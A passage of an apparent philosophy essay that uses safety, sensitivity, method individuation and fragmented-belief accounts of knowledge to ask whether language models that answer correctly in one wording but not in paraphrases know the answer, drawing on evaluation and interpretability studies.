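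It also matters who writes the prompts. Suppose a prankster nearly replaced the user's plain question with a confusing equivalent that the model gets wrong. In a similar case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks pure water beside a stranger who has just won a lottery. If the stranger had lost, the stranger would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass. Pritchard denies that the drinker knows the water is pure, because in that environment it could so easily have contained toxin. Bogardus replies that the danger came before the drinker formed the belief and doesn't make the way they formed it unsafe.

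On Pritchard's view, a model that faces a prankster may not know the answer even to a plain question. Someone could use Bogardus's view to defend the model, by saying that the danger of *any* other wording had passed by the time the user pressed Enter. Bogardus suggests asking whether a person formed a belief "in a way that could very easily have delivered error". A model using greedy decoding could not have given another answer if the way is "answering this exact string of characters", but it could have if the way is "answering a question about Australia's capital". This defence therefore depends on premise 3.

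Searching for wordings that make a model answer falsely is a good way to find counterexamples, as long as someone checks whether an ordinary user could easily have typed them. The search's success rate does not measure how often users get false answers, and it overstates how many answers are unsafe if many of the successful wordings are strange.

### False answers and abstentions

Premise 4 is that the model would have come to believe something false. This premise fails if the model answers the paraphrase with "I don't know", because abstaining violates adherence but not safety.

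The table applies this distinction to other replies to a paraphrase of "What is the capital of Australia?", assuming the model answered the original question correctly.

| Reply to the paraphrase | Adherence | Safety relative to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Intact | Intact |
| "I don't know" | Broken | Intact |
| "Sydney" | Broken | Broken |
| "Australia has no official capital" | Broken | Broken |
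| "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure" | Broken | Unclear |

The answer "Australia has no official capital" makes a false claim, although it may look like a refusal because it names no city. "Possibly Sydney" is harder to classify. A grader who looks only for the name of a city will mark it wrong, but a person who said it might only be guessing. A model might also name a city that doesn't exist, and some philosophers hold that a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing is neither true nor false. Hawthorne would still count such an answer as an error, because it is a failed attempt at a true belief.

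Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong can't separate safety from adherence. The three-way grading that Faghih and colleagues used for factual answers can. But strict accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, counts an abstention as a failure, so it is closer to a measure of adherence. A measure of safety would take the questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording and count how many got a *false* answer in at least one paraphrase.

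The difference could change how models compare. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had similar rates of differing verdicts. But on a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 10.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4o declined 53.6 percent. More of GPT-4o's differing verdicts therefore probably involved abstentions, which don't count against safety.

Techniques that discourage abstention can make a model's beliefs less safe. When models had to paraphrase each question before answering, most abstained less often, but their wrong answers increased more than their right ones. The small gain in correct answers comes with a large loss for anyone who wants the model to avoid false beliefs.

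A model can also easily achieve safety by abstaining. If it answered one wording correctly and declined twenty others, it would be perfectly safe, though few people would find it useful. Pritchard would allow that such a model could know the answer, as with the person whose confidence about the date of Hastings comes and goes, but Nozick would not, because he requires adherence.

### One record judged by each version

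Suppose a model correctly answers "Canberra" to a user's question, and a researcher then tries 20 close paraphrases. The model answers "Canberra" to 18, "Sydney" to one and "I don't know" to one. We exclude the abstention when judging safety because the model formed no belief. Of the remaining 19 answers, one is false, or 5.3 percent.

This counts every wording equally, but we could instead weight the wordings by how often users type them. Suppose 1 percent of users type the wording that leads to the abstention. The table shows the results if the "Sydney" wording is very common or very rare, with the other 18 wordings making up the rest.

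| Condition | All wordings equally common | 40% of users type the "Sydney" wording | 1 in 10,000 types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False share of answers given | 5.3% | 40.4% | 0.01% |
| No false answer in any close case | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| None in nearly all close cases | Borderline | Unsafe | Safe |
| None in most close cases | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Pritchard's weighted version | Depends on the wording | Unsafe | Safe, if the wording is not very close |
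| Adherence | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The weights make no difference to the strong version, because every wording in the example is assumed to be close. They matter most for the "nearly all" version, where a single failure can make an answer unsafe or hardly count, depending on how many users type that wording.

For Pritchard's version, high frequency is good evidence that a wording is close, but low frequency is weak evidence that it is distant. If 40 percent of users type a wording, another user could very easily have typed it. A wording that only one user in 10,000 types may still be very close, because an ordinary sentence can be rare simply for having many equally ordinary alternatives. Weighting by frequency estimates how often users are misled, which is useful to know but is not what Pritchard means by closeness.

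### How little a clean record proves

Now suppose that the model passes every paraphrase. If it would give a false answer to a share p of all the wordings that users might type, the chance that n randomly chosen wordings reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, we can rule out only values of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest failure rate that remains possible is

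p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random paraphrases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With five paraphrases, for example, a model that fails on 45 percent of wordings would still pass all five about one time in twenty. Faghih and colleagues had between eight and nine paraphrases per question for GSM8K, so a model could answer every version of a problem correctly and still have a failure rate of around 30 percent on it. Lowering that possible failure rate to 0.1 percent would take 2,995 paraphrases of a single question.

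The formula assumes that the paraphrases are a random sample of what users type. Paraphrases that a language model writes on request are not a random sample, and they may miss the wordings that cause failures. Abstentions weaken the evidence further. If a model declines 10 of 20 paraphrases and answers the other 10 correctly, the upper limit on its rate of false answers, among the wordings it attempts, is 26 percent, compared with 14 percent if it had answered all 20 correctly.

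Testing more questions doesn't solve the problem. If a model passes one random paraphrase for each of 1,000 random questions, its average failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But a model that failed on every paraphrase of 0.2 percent of questions would still have about a 14 percent chance of passing this test, and its original answers to those questions would be about as unsafe as possible.

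## Whether different wordings call on the same method

If a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase of it wrong, the error counts against its having known the answer only if it would have used the same method for both wordings. Someone who thinks the model did know the answer can deny that the method was the same by treating the wording as part of the method.

### Why safety holds the method fixed

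In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but her family would have told her so even if he were ill. The example is a problem for safety as well as for sensitivity. Suppose half the boy's class has flu, so he could easily have caught it too. In the close case where he did, he stays at home, the family says he is fine, and she believes something false. If that case counted, she would not know that he is well even while she watches him run around the garden. Safety theorists therefore hold the method fixed too, which excludes the case because she would be relying on what her family told her instead of what she saw.

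It also matters where the method enters the condition. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, gives the grandmother such bad eyesight that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. She still believes, correctly, that her grandson is well, but intuitively she doesn't know it. Zhao compares two ways of adding the method to sensitivity:

- If he were ill and she judged by looking at him, she would not believe that he is well.
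- If he were ill, she would not believe, by looking at him, that he is well.

Her belief fails the first version, because her eyesight is so bad that she would look at a sick boy and think him healthy. It passes the second, because if he were sick he would be at home and she would form no belief by looking.

Zhao criticizes sensitivity, but the definition of safety used so far has the same gap. In every close case in which the grandmother looks at her grandson and believes he is well, he is well, because the family keeps him away whenever he is ill. Only his being ill could reveal a fault in her eyesight, and whenever he is ill she uses another method. A paraphrase test could fail in the same way, because if every new wording brings in a new method, no paraphrase can reveal a fault in the old one.

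### The wording as part of the method

In the Canberra example, the defence is that the model answered "What is the capital of Australia?" by a method that includes responding to those particular words, while "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" triggers a different, bad method. On this view, the model knew the capital, and the answer "Sydney" is as irrelevant as the family's lie. The paraphrase showed only that the model also has an unreliable way of answering.

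Some philosophers divide methods this finely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for Williamson, seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases for belief. Judging from a ring that one person is married also has a different basis from judging the same of another person, if only one of them wears the ring reliably. The encyclopedia explains the appeal of this view with the example of someone who looks at a pencil on a desk, then walks backwards until it is a blur. From close up they know that it is a pencil, but from across the room they could easily be wrong. If looking from both distances were one method, the possible mistake from across the room would take away the knowledge they had at the desk.

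A plain question and a convoluted one may likewise call on different methods, which could partly explain why a model gets a question with a double negative wrong. This explanation is weaker for the two questions about Australia, since both are short and clear.

Nozick would limit such excuses, because he held that a difference in method must be accessible to the believer. Williamson and Pritchard reject this requirement. Pritchard argues that people can be mistaken about which method they used, and that the method they actually used determines whether their belief is safe. A difference between two hidden processes inside a model could therefore be enough to make them two methods on Williamson and Pritchard's view, but not on Nozick's.

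### When every true answer becomes safe

The defence has no obvious limit. If a model uses greedy decoding and its method is "answering exactly this string with these weights", it could not have given any other answer by that method. Every correct answer to a question about a stable fact is then safe, however accidental, so requiring safety as well as truth would rule out none of them. The same defence would cover the random calculator that displayed 156 for 12 × 13, if we described its method as "displaying whatever the exact state of the circuit produces".

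Williamson's own condition blocks this move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires a safe belief to avoid error on similar bases, not just on the same one. He extends this to similar propositions: if someone knows P on basis B, then any proposition close to P that they believe in a close case, on a basis close to B, must be true. "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" are rival answers to one question, and two ordinary wordings of that question look like similar bases. Anyone who uses Williamson's fine distinctions to defend the model must therefore explain why an error on a similar basis doesn't matter.

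Sosa and Pritchard don't add this requirement. Both allow a false belief in a close case if it comes from a different method, so on their views the defence depends entirely on what counts as a different method.

### The generality problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the *generality problem*. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it in 1998 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every actual process belongs to many types, some more reliable than others. Without a rule for which type matters, we can't use reliabilism to determine whether the belief is justified. Williamson acknowledges that the problem also arises for safety.

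The table shows it with invented figures for a model that has just answered "Canberra".

| Description of what the model did | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answered a question | 70% |
| Named a country's capital | 97% |
| Named a capital that is not the country's largest city | 80% |
| Answered an ordinary question about Australia's capital | 90% |
| Answered this exact string by greedy decoding | 100% |

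All five descriptions are true, and nothing in the answer itself tells us which one to use.

Making safety relative to a question solves part of the problem, because the model's record on other countries no longer matters. We still have to decide which circumstances count when the model answers this question. The table compares three ways of deciding this with the exact-wording view, and shows whether each treats a changed prompt as calling on the same method as the original question.

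| What defines the method | Natural paraphrase | Question after another user's false claim | Question with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Same | Same | Same, if search is part of the model |
| The kind of question | Same | Different | Different |
| The internal route to the answer | Depends on the model | Probably different | Different |
| The exact wording | Different | Different | Different |

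Defining the method as the whole model is simple, since the weights don't change between prompts. But under this definition, answers that the model merely repeats from a misleading conversation also come from the same method. We don't judge people this way. The grandmother uses the same brain whether she looks or listens, but looking and listening are different methods.

The whole-model view becomes much stricter if we also drop the restriction to one question. In another example from the encyclopedia, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. One card says that oranges are fruits, and the next says that America is a province of Australia. On one of Williamson's formulations, Pat does not know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have led to the false belief about America. By that standard, one false answer on any subject in a close case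 could prevent all of a model's true answers from counting as knowledge.

Dividing methods by kind of question is closer to ordinary practice. Zhao lists perception, memory, testimony, deduction and induction as examples of methods. For a model, recalling a fact in reply to a plain question would be one method, and working out a sum would be another. Natural paraphrases of a factual question would then use the same method. But we can invent kinds to suit the result, such as "questions about capitals that contain the word 'serves'". Zhao warns that a theorist who is free to choose how to bring in the method in each case can easily get the right verdicts, but that this success is ad hoc.

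The remaining option is to distinguish methods by how the model gets from the question to the answer. This seems to capture why looking and listening are different methods, since the information reaches the grandmother in different ways. But it has the awkward consequence that the more separate routes a model uses, the more easily its correct answers count as safe. Suppose one model reaches a fact by the same route from 20 wordings and gets 19 right, while another uses a separate route for each wording and gets 10 right. On the strict view of safety, the first model's single error makes all 19 of its correct answers unsafe, because they share a route with it. The second model's 10 correct answers are all safe, because no error shares their routes.

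A pupil might answer "1066" when asked when the Battle of Hastings took place, but "1215" when asked in what year it was fought. If his teacher discovers that he had memorised a flashcard with the first question on it, she will probably conclude that he had learned a reply rather than the date. Using a different method for the second question explains his mistake, but it doesn't make his correct answer look more like knowledge.

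### Movement inside the model

Whatever we decide about methods, researchers can measure how similarly a model processes two prompts. Shi and colleagues, whose October 2026 study found more stable hidden states for mathematics than for facts, calculate a stability score for each item:

1. They record the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and average it over the prompts of each type: paraphrases, changes of format, added context and translations.
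2. They remove the movement that items share. Translating a question into French, for example, may shift the hidden states of all questions in much the same way.
3. They measure how far the adjusted state still is from the state for the original question, and divide this by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind.
4. They take the median over the types of prompt and average it over the last quarter of the model's layers, which gives the drift D.

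The score is then

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

A score of 1 means that nothing moved beyond the shared shift, and a score of 0.5 means that the item moved as far as the typical distance between two different items. Across the 16 models, average stability on factual questions ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. It was below 0.5 for nine of them, so their average drift was larger than the typical distance between different facts. These models may still have kept the facts distinct, because a state can move a long way without moving towards another fact.

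To test whether stability predicts correct answers, the researchers took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. They calculated stability from all but one type of prompt, then measured accuracy on the remaining type. For Qwen2.5-7B, high-stability items stayed correct 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for low-stability items.

This correlation does not show that steadier states cause steadier answers, since a model may have both for facts that appeared often in its training text. The accuracy figures also combine all four types of prompt, several of which change the prompt more than a paraphrase does. Leaving paraphrases out of the score hardly changed the ranking of items (rank correlation 0.97), so the score reflects much more than sensitivity to wording.

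The stability score also adds little to what can be predicted from the model's outputs. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which answers would fail, and rated it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.7150 using features of the output alone and 0.7169 with the stability score added. A second measure, which tracks whether related items keep the same relative positions, was more useful, and the two together reached 0.7333.

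An intervention in the same study gives stronger evidence about what the hidden states do. While a model processed a changed prompt, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the original question. As a control, they used the state from a different item about the same kind of relation. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after each replacement.

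| Depth of the replaced state | From the same item | From a different item |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% of the way through the layers | 38% | 36% |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

In the last quarter of the layers, the state carries information about the particular item, and the model can use it whichever prompt it came from. The model's final steps therefore seem to be much the same across prompts. But by that stage the state may already contain the answer, such as "Canberra", so replacing the state may simply supply that answer. Nearer the middle layers, replacing the state with one from the same item made almost no difference compared with the control, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two prompts retrieve the fact in the same way.

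A model may also use several routes at once. *Methods Matter* describes how Nozick dealt separately with beliefs that rest on more than one method. In his example, a father believes his son is innocent partly because of evidence in court and partly out of faith in him, and Nozick asks which method outweighs the other. Similarly, a question about Australia's capital might activate one link to Canberra and another to Sydney, the country's best-known city, and the wording might affect which link is stronger. The two examples from *Hallucination-R1*, in which a paraphrase shifted the later layers towards the wrong answer, would be consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the defence fails even on the internal view, because both wordings use both routes and the correct route prevailed only narrowly.

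### How varied training text changes the route

Researchers can examine hidden states to see where a fact ends up in a model, and control the model's training to learn how it got there. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, with details such as the person's birthday, university and employer. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

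| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and random order | 96.6% |

Models that had seen one biography per person could reproduce it almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Varying only the wording helped, but less than varying the order of the sentences.

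To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the details from a model's hidden states as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently learned which employer followed a given combination of birthday, university and subject, but had not linked the employer to the person's name. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified almost every detail before any of them appeared in the text.

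This is good evidence that a model can retrieve a fact from a familiar passage but not from a plain question. It is weaker evidence about paraphrased questions, because the test used only one wording for each detail. The result also depended on the training schedule. When training mixed questions about half the people with the biographies from the start, one biography per person was enough for 86.6 percent accuracy on questions about the other half.

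In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained models of 1 and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary training text. They did this ten times, 100 training steps apart, repeating some passages word for word and paraphrasing others. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of a sentence from the passage, and to the same ending when the rest of the sentence was reworded.

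The model improved more on the original sentence than on the reworded one when it trained on identical passages. This gap almost disappeared when it trained on paraphrases, so varied text made the model's knowledge of a fact less dependent on one wording, at least by this measure. It did not make the fact easier to learn overall. Identical passages produced larger gains at first, even on reworded sentences, but the model generally forgot them faster, and the two approaches ended at about the same level. At the latest stage of training that the researchers tested, however, the model forgot reworded sentences equally fast after both kinds of training.

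Later work suggests the two studies differ partly because of batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96, while Chang and colleagues mostly used 2,048. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues trained existing models on recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical reports. With small batches, paraphrases helped models of 7 billion weights or more. At a batch size of 64, a 7-billion-weight model got worse after about 20 exposures to the same text, but kept improving until about 40 when it also saw paraphrases. At a batch size of 256, most of the benefit was gone. Lee and colleagues say Chang's team found that paraphrasing degraded factual learning, but this overstates the result, since the two methods finished nearly level.

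Training on new explanations of the material helped more than training on paraphrases. Before training on a set of documents, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.3 percent of multiple-choice questions about facts stated in them. At a batch size of 1,024, repeated training on the original documents raised its accuracy to 37.2 percent. Accuracy was 37.5 percent when the training included paraphrases, and 42.3 percent when it used only textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages based on the documents.

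Training text with too little variety can also cause errors that later training doesn't fix. *Facts in Stats* (2025) placed artificial facts in different sentence templates. Models took longer to learn facts that appeared in more templates. But with very little variety, they made severe errors in unfamiliar templates, and extra training didn't significantly help in most of the setups.

A more capable model may not need varied examples of each fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one after another. For each fact, the model saw either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. Even when it saw only the repeated statement, it answered paraphrased questions well soon after learning a fact. This may be because it had already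 learned from other text how differently worded questions relate, which the small models trained from scratch had not.

Those answers did not last. After learning 20 facts, the model correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the earlier ones if it had trained only on repeated statements, and 46 percent if it had trained on varied examples. To find the cause, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training for the first fact separately from the training for the later ten.

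| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures show how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly. This depended on how it learned the later facts, with no clear effect from how it had learned the original one. A fragile answer is not reliable evidence that the model learned the fact from a single wording, because later training may have damaged a way of recalling the fact that once worked well.

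### What remains a choice

Experiments like these could show a good deal about a particular failed paraphrase without requiring a theory of knowledge. Researchers can check whether the two wordings lead to similar internal states, whether moving a state from one prompt to the other corrects the answer, and at what depth in the model the correction starts to work. If they control the model's training, they can also compare facts that appeared in one form during training with facts that appeared in many.

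Such experiments can't determine how different two routes must be to count as two methods. As with closeness, we have to decide this before seeing the answers and apply the same standard to successes and failures. A defender who dismisses failed paraphrases because they call on a different method can't then cite successes on equally different wordings as evidence that the answer was safe.

For plain factual questions, the kind of question seems the best guide to whether two wordings call on the same method. A user chooses between two ordinary wordings without knowing what either will activate inside the model, and relies on the answer in the same way. On this view, the two questions about Australia's capital call on the same method, even if the model turns out to process them differently. Continuing a memorised biography from its opening is a different task, so an error there would not count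 against the model's answer to a plain question about the same person.

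## Whether a fragile correct answer expresses a belief at all

The case against a model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another assumes that both answers express beliefs. There are at least three ways to interpret such a model. It may have no belief about Australia's capital and have guessed both times. It may have a *blocked belief*, where it believes Canberra is the capital but can't always retrieve that belief. Or its belief may be *divided*, so that it takes Canberra to be the capital when answering some questions and Sydney when answering others.

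If the model guessed, "Sydney" didn't express a false belief, so it can't make another belief unsafe. But on the usual view the model still didn't know the capital, because knowledge requires belief. If the belief was blocked, "Sydney" was more like a slip of the tongue. A mother who calls her son by his brother's name doesn't believe it is his, and she knew the right name all along. The safety argument works as stated only if the belief was divided, because that is the only case where the model believes something false when it answers "Sydney".

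Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) discuss an exam candidate who has learned a date, panics, and writes it down correctly while feeling that she is guessing. More of the people they surveyed said she knew the date than said she believed it. A model that seems unsure might likewise know the answer. But the candidate's answer came from what she had learned, and a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model's answer came from something it had learned.

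We usually learn what people believe from what they sincerely say. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, a puzzle called Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. The models mostly treated the sentences as absurd, and most accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But when the models judged who might have said such a sentence, they included speakers who, according to the models' own earlier choices, would not have said it. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The tests were about an imaginary speaker called Robin, so they don't show whether a model's own answers express beliefs.

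### Memory and opinion in people

People's answers also depend on how someone asks. In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone gave high-school students lists of words grouped into categories, such as weapons, and then tested their memory. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than students who got a blank sheet. When the second group later saw the names, they recalled words they had missed. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that the words had been *available* in memory but not *accessible* without the cue.

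This is good evidence for blocked memories, but a category name also makes guessing easier, since anyone can list a few weapons. To tell recall from guessing, an experimenter has to count the wrong words as well as the right ones, and the same is true when testing models.

Opinion surveys resemble paraphrase tests. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported asking comparable groups of Americans about public speeches against democracy. 62 percent said no when asked whether the United States should allow them, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Forbidding something seems equivalent to not allowing it, so at least 16 percent of people would apparently have given conflicting answers to the two questions.

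In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question changed almost at random from one interview to the next, and he inferred that these people had no real opinion. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. The first explanation resembles guessing and the second resembles divided belief, but inconsistent answers alone aren't enough to tell which is right, for people or for models.

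### Information tied to a question

An account of divided belief needs a way to describe what a divided mind contains. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These sorted listings by number, so a hacker could quickly find out who had a given number. They held the same information as ordinary phone books but made it accessible for different purposes.

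Memory can work the same way. In one of their examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with it. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

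Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an *access table*, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. For the model in the Canberra example, it might look like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked "What is the capital of Australia?" | Canberra is the capital |
| Asked "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" | Sydney is the capital |

Jack's table has an empty row where the model's table has a false answer. An empty row is a natural way to represent a blocked belief, and it fits a model that replies "I don't know" better than one that replies "Sydney".

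A model that gives "Canberra" a high probability in one wording and "Sydney" a high probability in the other may have a different confident answer for each wording, rather than confidence split between the two cities. It is like a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. If she were merely unsure, she would hesitate on both occasions. In later work, Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a different choice the person faces.

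The two-row table above may be too detailed, though. Elga and Rayo warn that if the situations are too specific, a table only lists what someone would do, without explaining it. This table has a separate row for each wording, so it can't be used to predict the response to a third. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person are a better case for divided information. They could recite a biography but could rarely answer questions about it, and this held for thousands of people, so two rows describe them well. If a model's failures under paraphrase follow no such pattern, calling its belief divided redescribes the failures without explaining them.

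Other philosophers have reservations about the approach. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes the approach from a rival account of why people can't use all the information they have. Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of fragmented minds promising but "still a crude simplification". Schwarz's example is a chess player who doesn't notice that a move allows an easy checkmate, which is a problem "of access, not ignorance".

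### Between believing and not believing

We need a further rule to get from an access table to what the model believes. One simple rule is that someone believes whatever is accessible to them in at least one situation. By this rule, the model believes both that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is. Elga and Rayo reject the rule, but they note that David Lewis tentatively proposed a similar one for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any compartment of their mind knows it. Lewis's proposal would be the best philosophical support for treating a correct answer to one wording as a sign of knowledge, but it still requires that the compartment know the answer rather than be right by luck.

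Elga and Rayo prefer to ask whether someone is disposed to act and react in enough of the ways we expect of a believer. They take this from Eric Schwitzgebel, who has argued since *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is sometimes not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he says this of people who sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act as if they thought otherwise. For example, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and understands that he needs another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual.

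On this account, a model that answers "Canberra" in 19 wordings out of 20 comes close to an ordinary believer, while one that does so in half of them may be somewhere between believing and not believing. A paraphrase test samples only a small part of the relevant behaviour, because we would also expect a believer to correct someone who calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and to book a flight to Canberra when asked to arrange a visit to the capital.

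In-between belief makes the safety argument less definite, because if it is unclear whether the model believes Sydney is the capital, it is also unclear whether it has a false belief in a close case. Schwitzgebel's critics think a belief is a stored representation, which a mind either has or lacks, and would rather say the model's belief is blocked. Schwitzgebel continues the dispute in a 2026 chapter, "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!"

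### Lucky guesses and blocked beliefs

If a model often fails to express beliefs it has, a correct answer to at least one wording of a question might be enough to reveal a belief. Faghih and colleagues assume that it is enough when they measure what a model knows by whether it answers at least one wording correctly.

Lucky guesses based on partial information can inflate this measure a great deal. Suppose a model knows only the decade in which a minor prize was first awarded, and picks a year within it at random. Each guess has a one in ten chance of being right. If it guesses independently for each of k wordings, the chance of at least one correct answer is

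1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

With nine wordings, this comes to 61 percent. Judged by any-wording accuracy, the model would appear to know the year of most such prizes, though it knew none of them.

In the SimpleQA experiment, models paraphrased each question before answering it. If paraphrasing gave them access to beliefs that the original wording had blocked, most of the additional answers should be right. The last two columns of the table show the share of attempted answers that were right, calculated from the published figures.

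| Model | Right, asked normally | Right, after paraphrasing | Right among attempts, asked normally | Right among attempts, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 45% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.1% | 17% | 5% |
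| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-3.5 gained about nine wrong answers for every additional right one, which looks much more like increased guessing than access to hidden knowledge. Even GPT-4.1, the best case for Faghih and colleagues, answered hardly any larger share of its attempted questions correctly. GPT-4o was more accurate on the questions it answered, but it answered fewer of them. The comparison also has no control in which models did a different preliminary task, so the paraphrases themselves may have contributed little.

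Reynolds (2026) predicts in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that checking a model's outputs against one another will help most when the problem is a lack of coherence, and that looking things up will help most when the problem is a missing record. This is a reason to expect weak results here, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by rewording the question.

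### Right answers that a model never gives

There is better evidence for hidden knowledge from inside models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score

A score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of its producing the answer, or from its hidden states. To get a score from hidden states, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether an answer was correct. They call knowledge hidden when this internal score separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than any score based on output.

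They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the internal score than with the best output score, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama 3 to 57 percent for Gemma 2. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, yet the internal score ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

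For 9 percent of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. If this is knowledge, counting correct outputs would miss it.

The same experiment also supports the opposite worry. The models produced at least one right answer to 44.3 percent of the questions, but the internal score picked out a right answer in only 23.7 percent. In nearly half the cases where a right answer turned up, this classifier, at least, found no sign in the model's hidden states that it was better than the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these right answers may have been guesses. Producing one correct answer among many is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge as they measure it.

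These results come from repeatedly sampling answers to a single wording of each question. The study's definition of knowledge averages K over all paraphrases of a question, but testing them all was impractical. So some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts might have appeared immediately with another wording, just as Jack recalls his neighbour's apartment number when someone mentions her name.

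It is also debatable whether ranking an answer correctly amounts to believing it. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise it on a list, and we often say that they knew it. But a classifier may pick up information that the model itself doesn't use. In Davide and Collovà (2026), *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a classifier read truth from the hidden states of the model Minerva-7B with 77 percent accuracy. Removing the direction the classifier relied on restored none of the correct answers that a false statement in the prompt had displaced, while removing the direction for the false word restored 11 of 25. There is little reason to expect that removing a signal of truth would restore correct answers, so the failure is weaker evidence than it may seem, but it shows that what researchers can read from a model need not control its answers.

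### Telling a guess from a conflict

The pattern of a model's wrong answers also helps to tell the three readings apart. If it guessed, its wrong answers should be scattered among the plausible options. If its belief is divided, two answers should keep recurring. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, turn this into a series of statistical tests. They put questions with three options to nine models, using 20 paraphrases and 100 sampled answers per question, and classify the results in this order:

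1. If most replies are refusals or fall outside the options, knowledge is *absent*.
2. If the replies don't differ significantly from an even spread over the options, knowledge is also absent.
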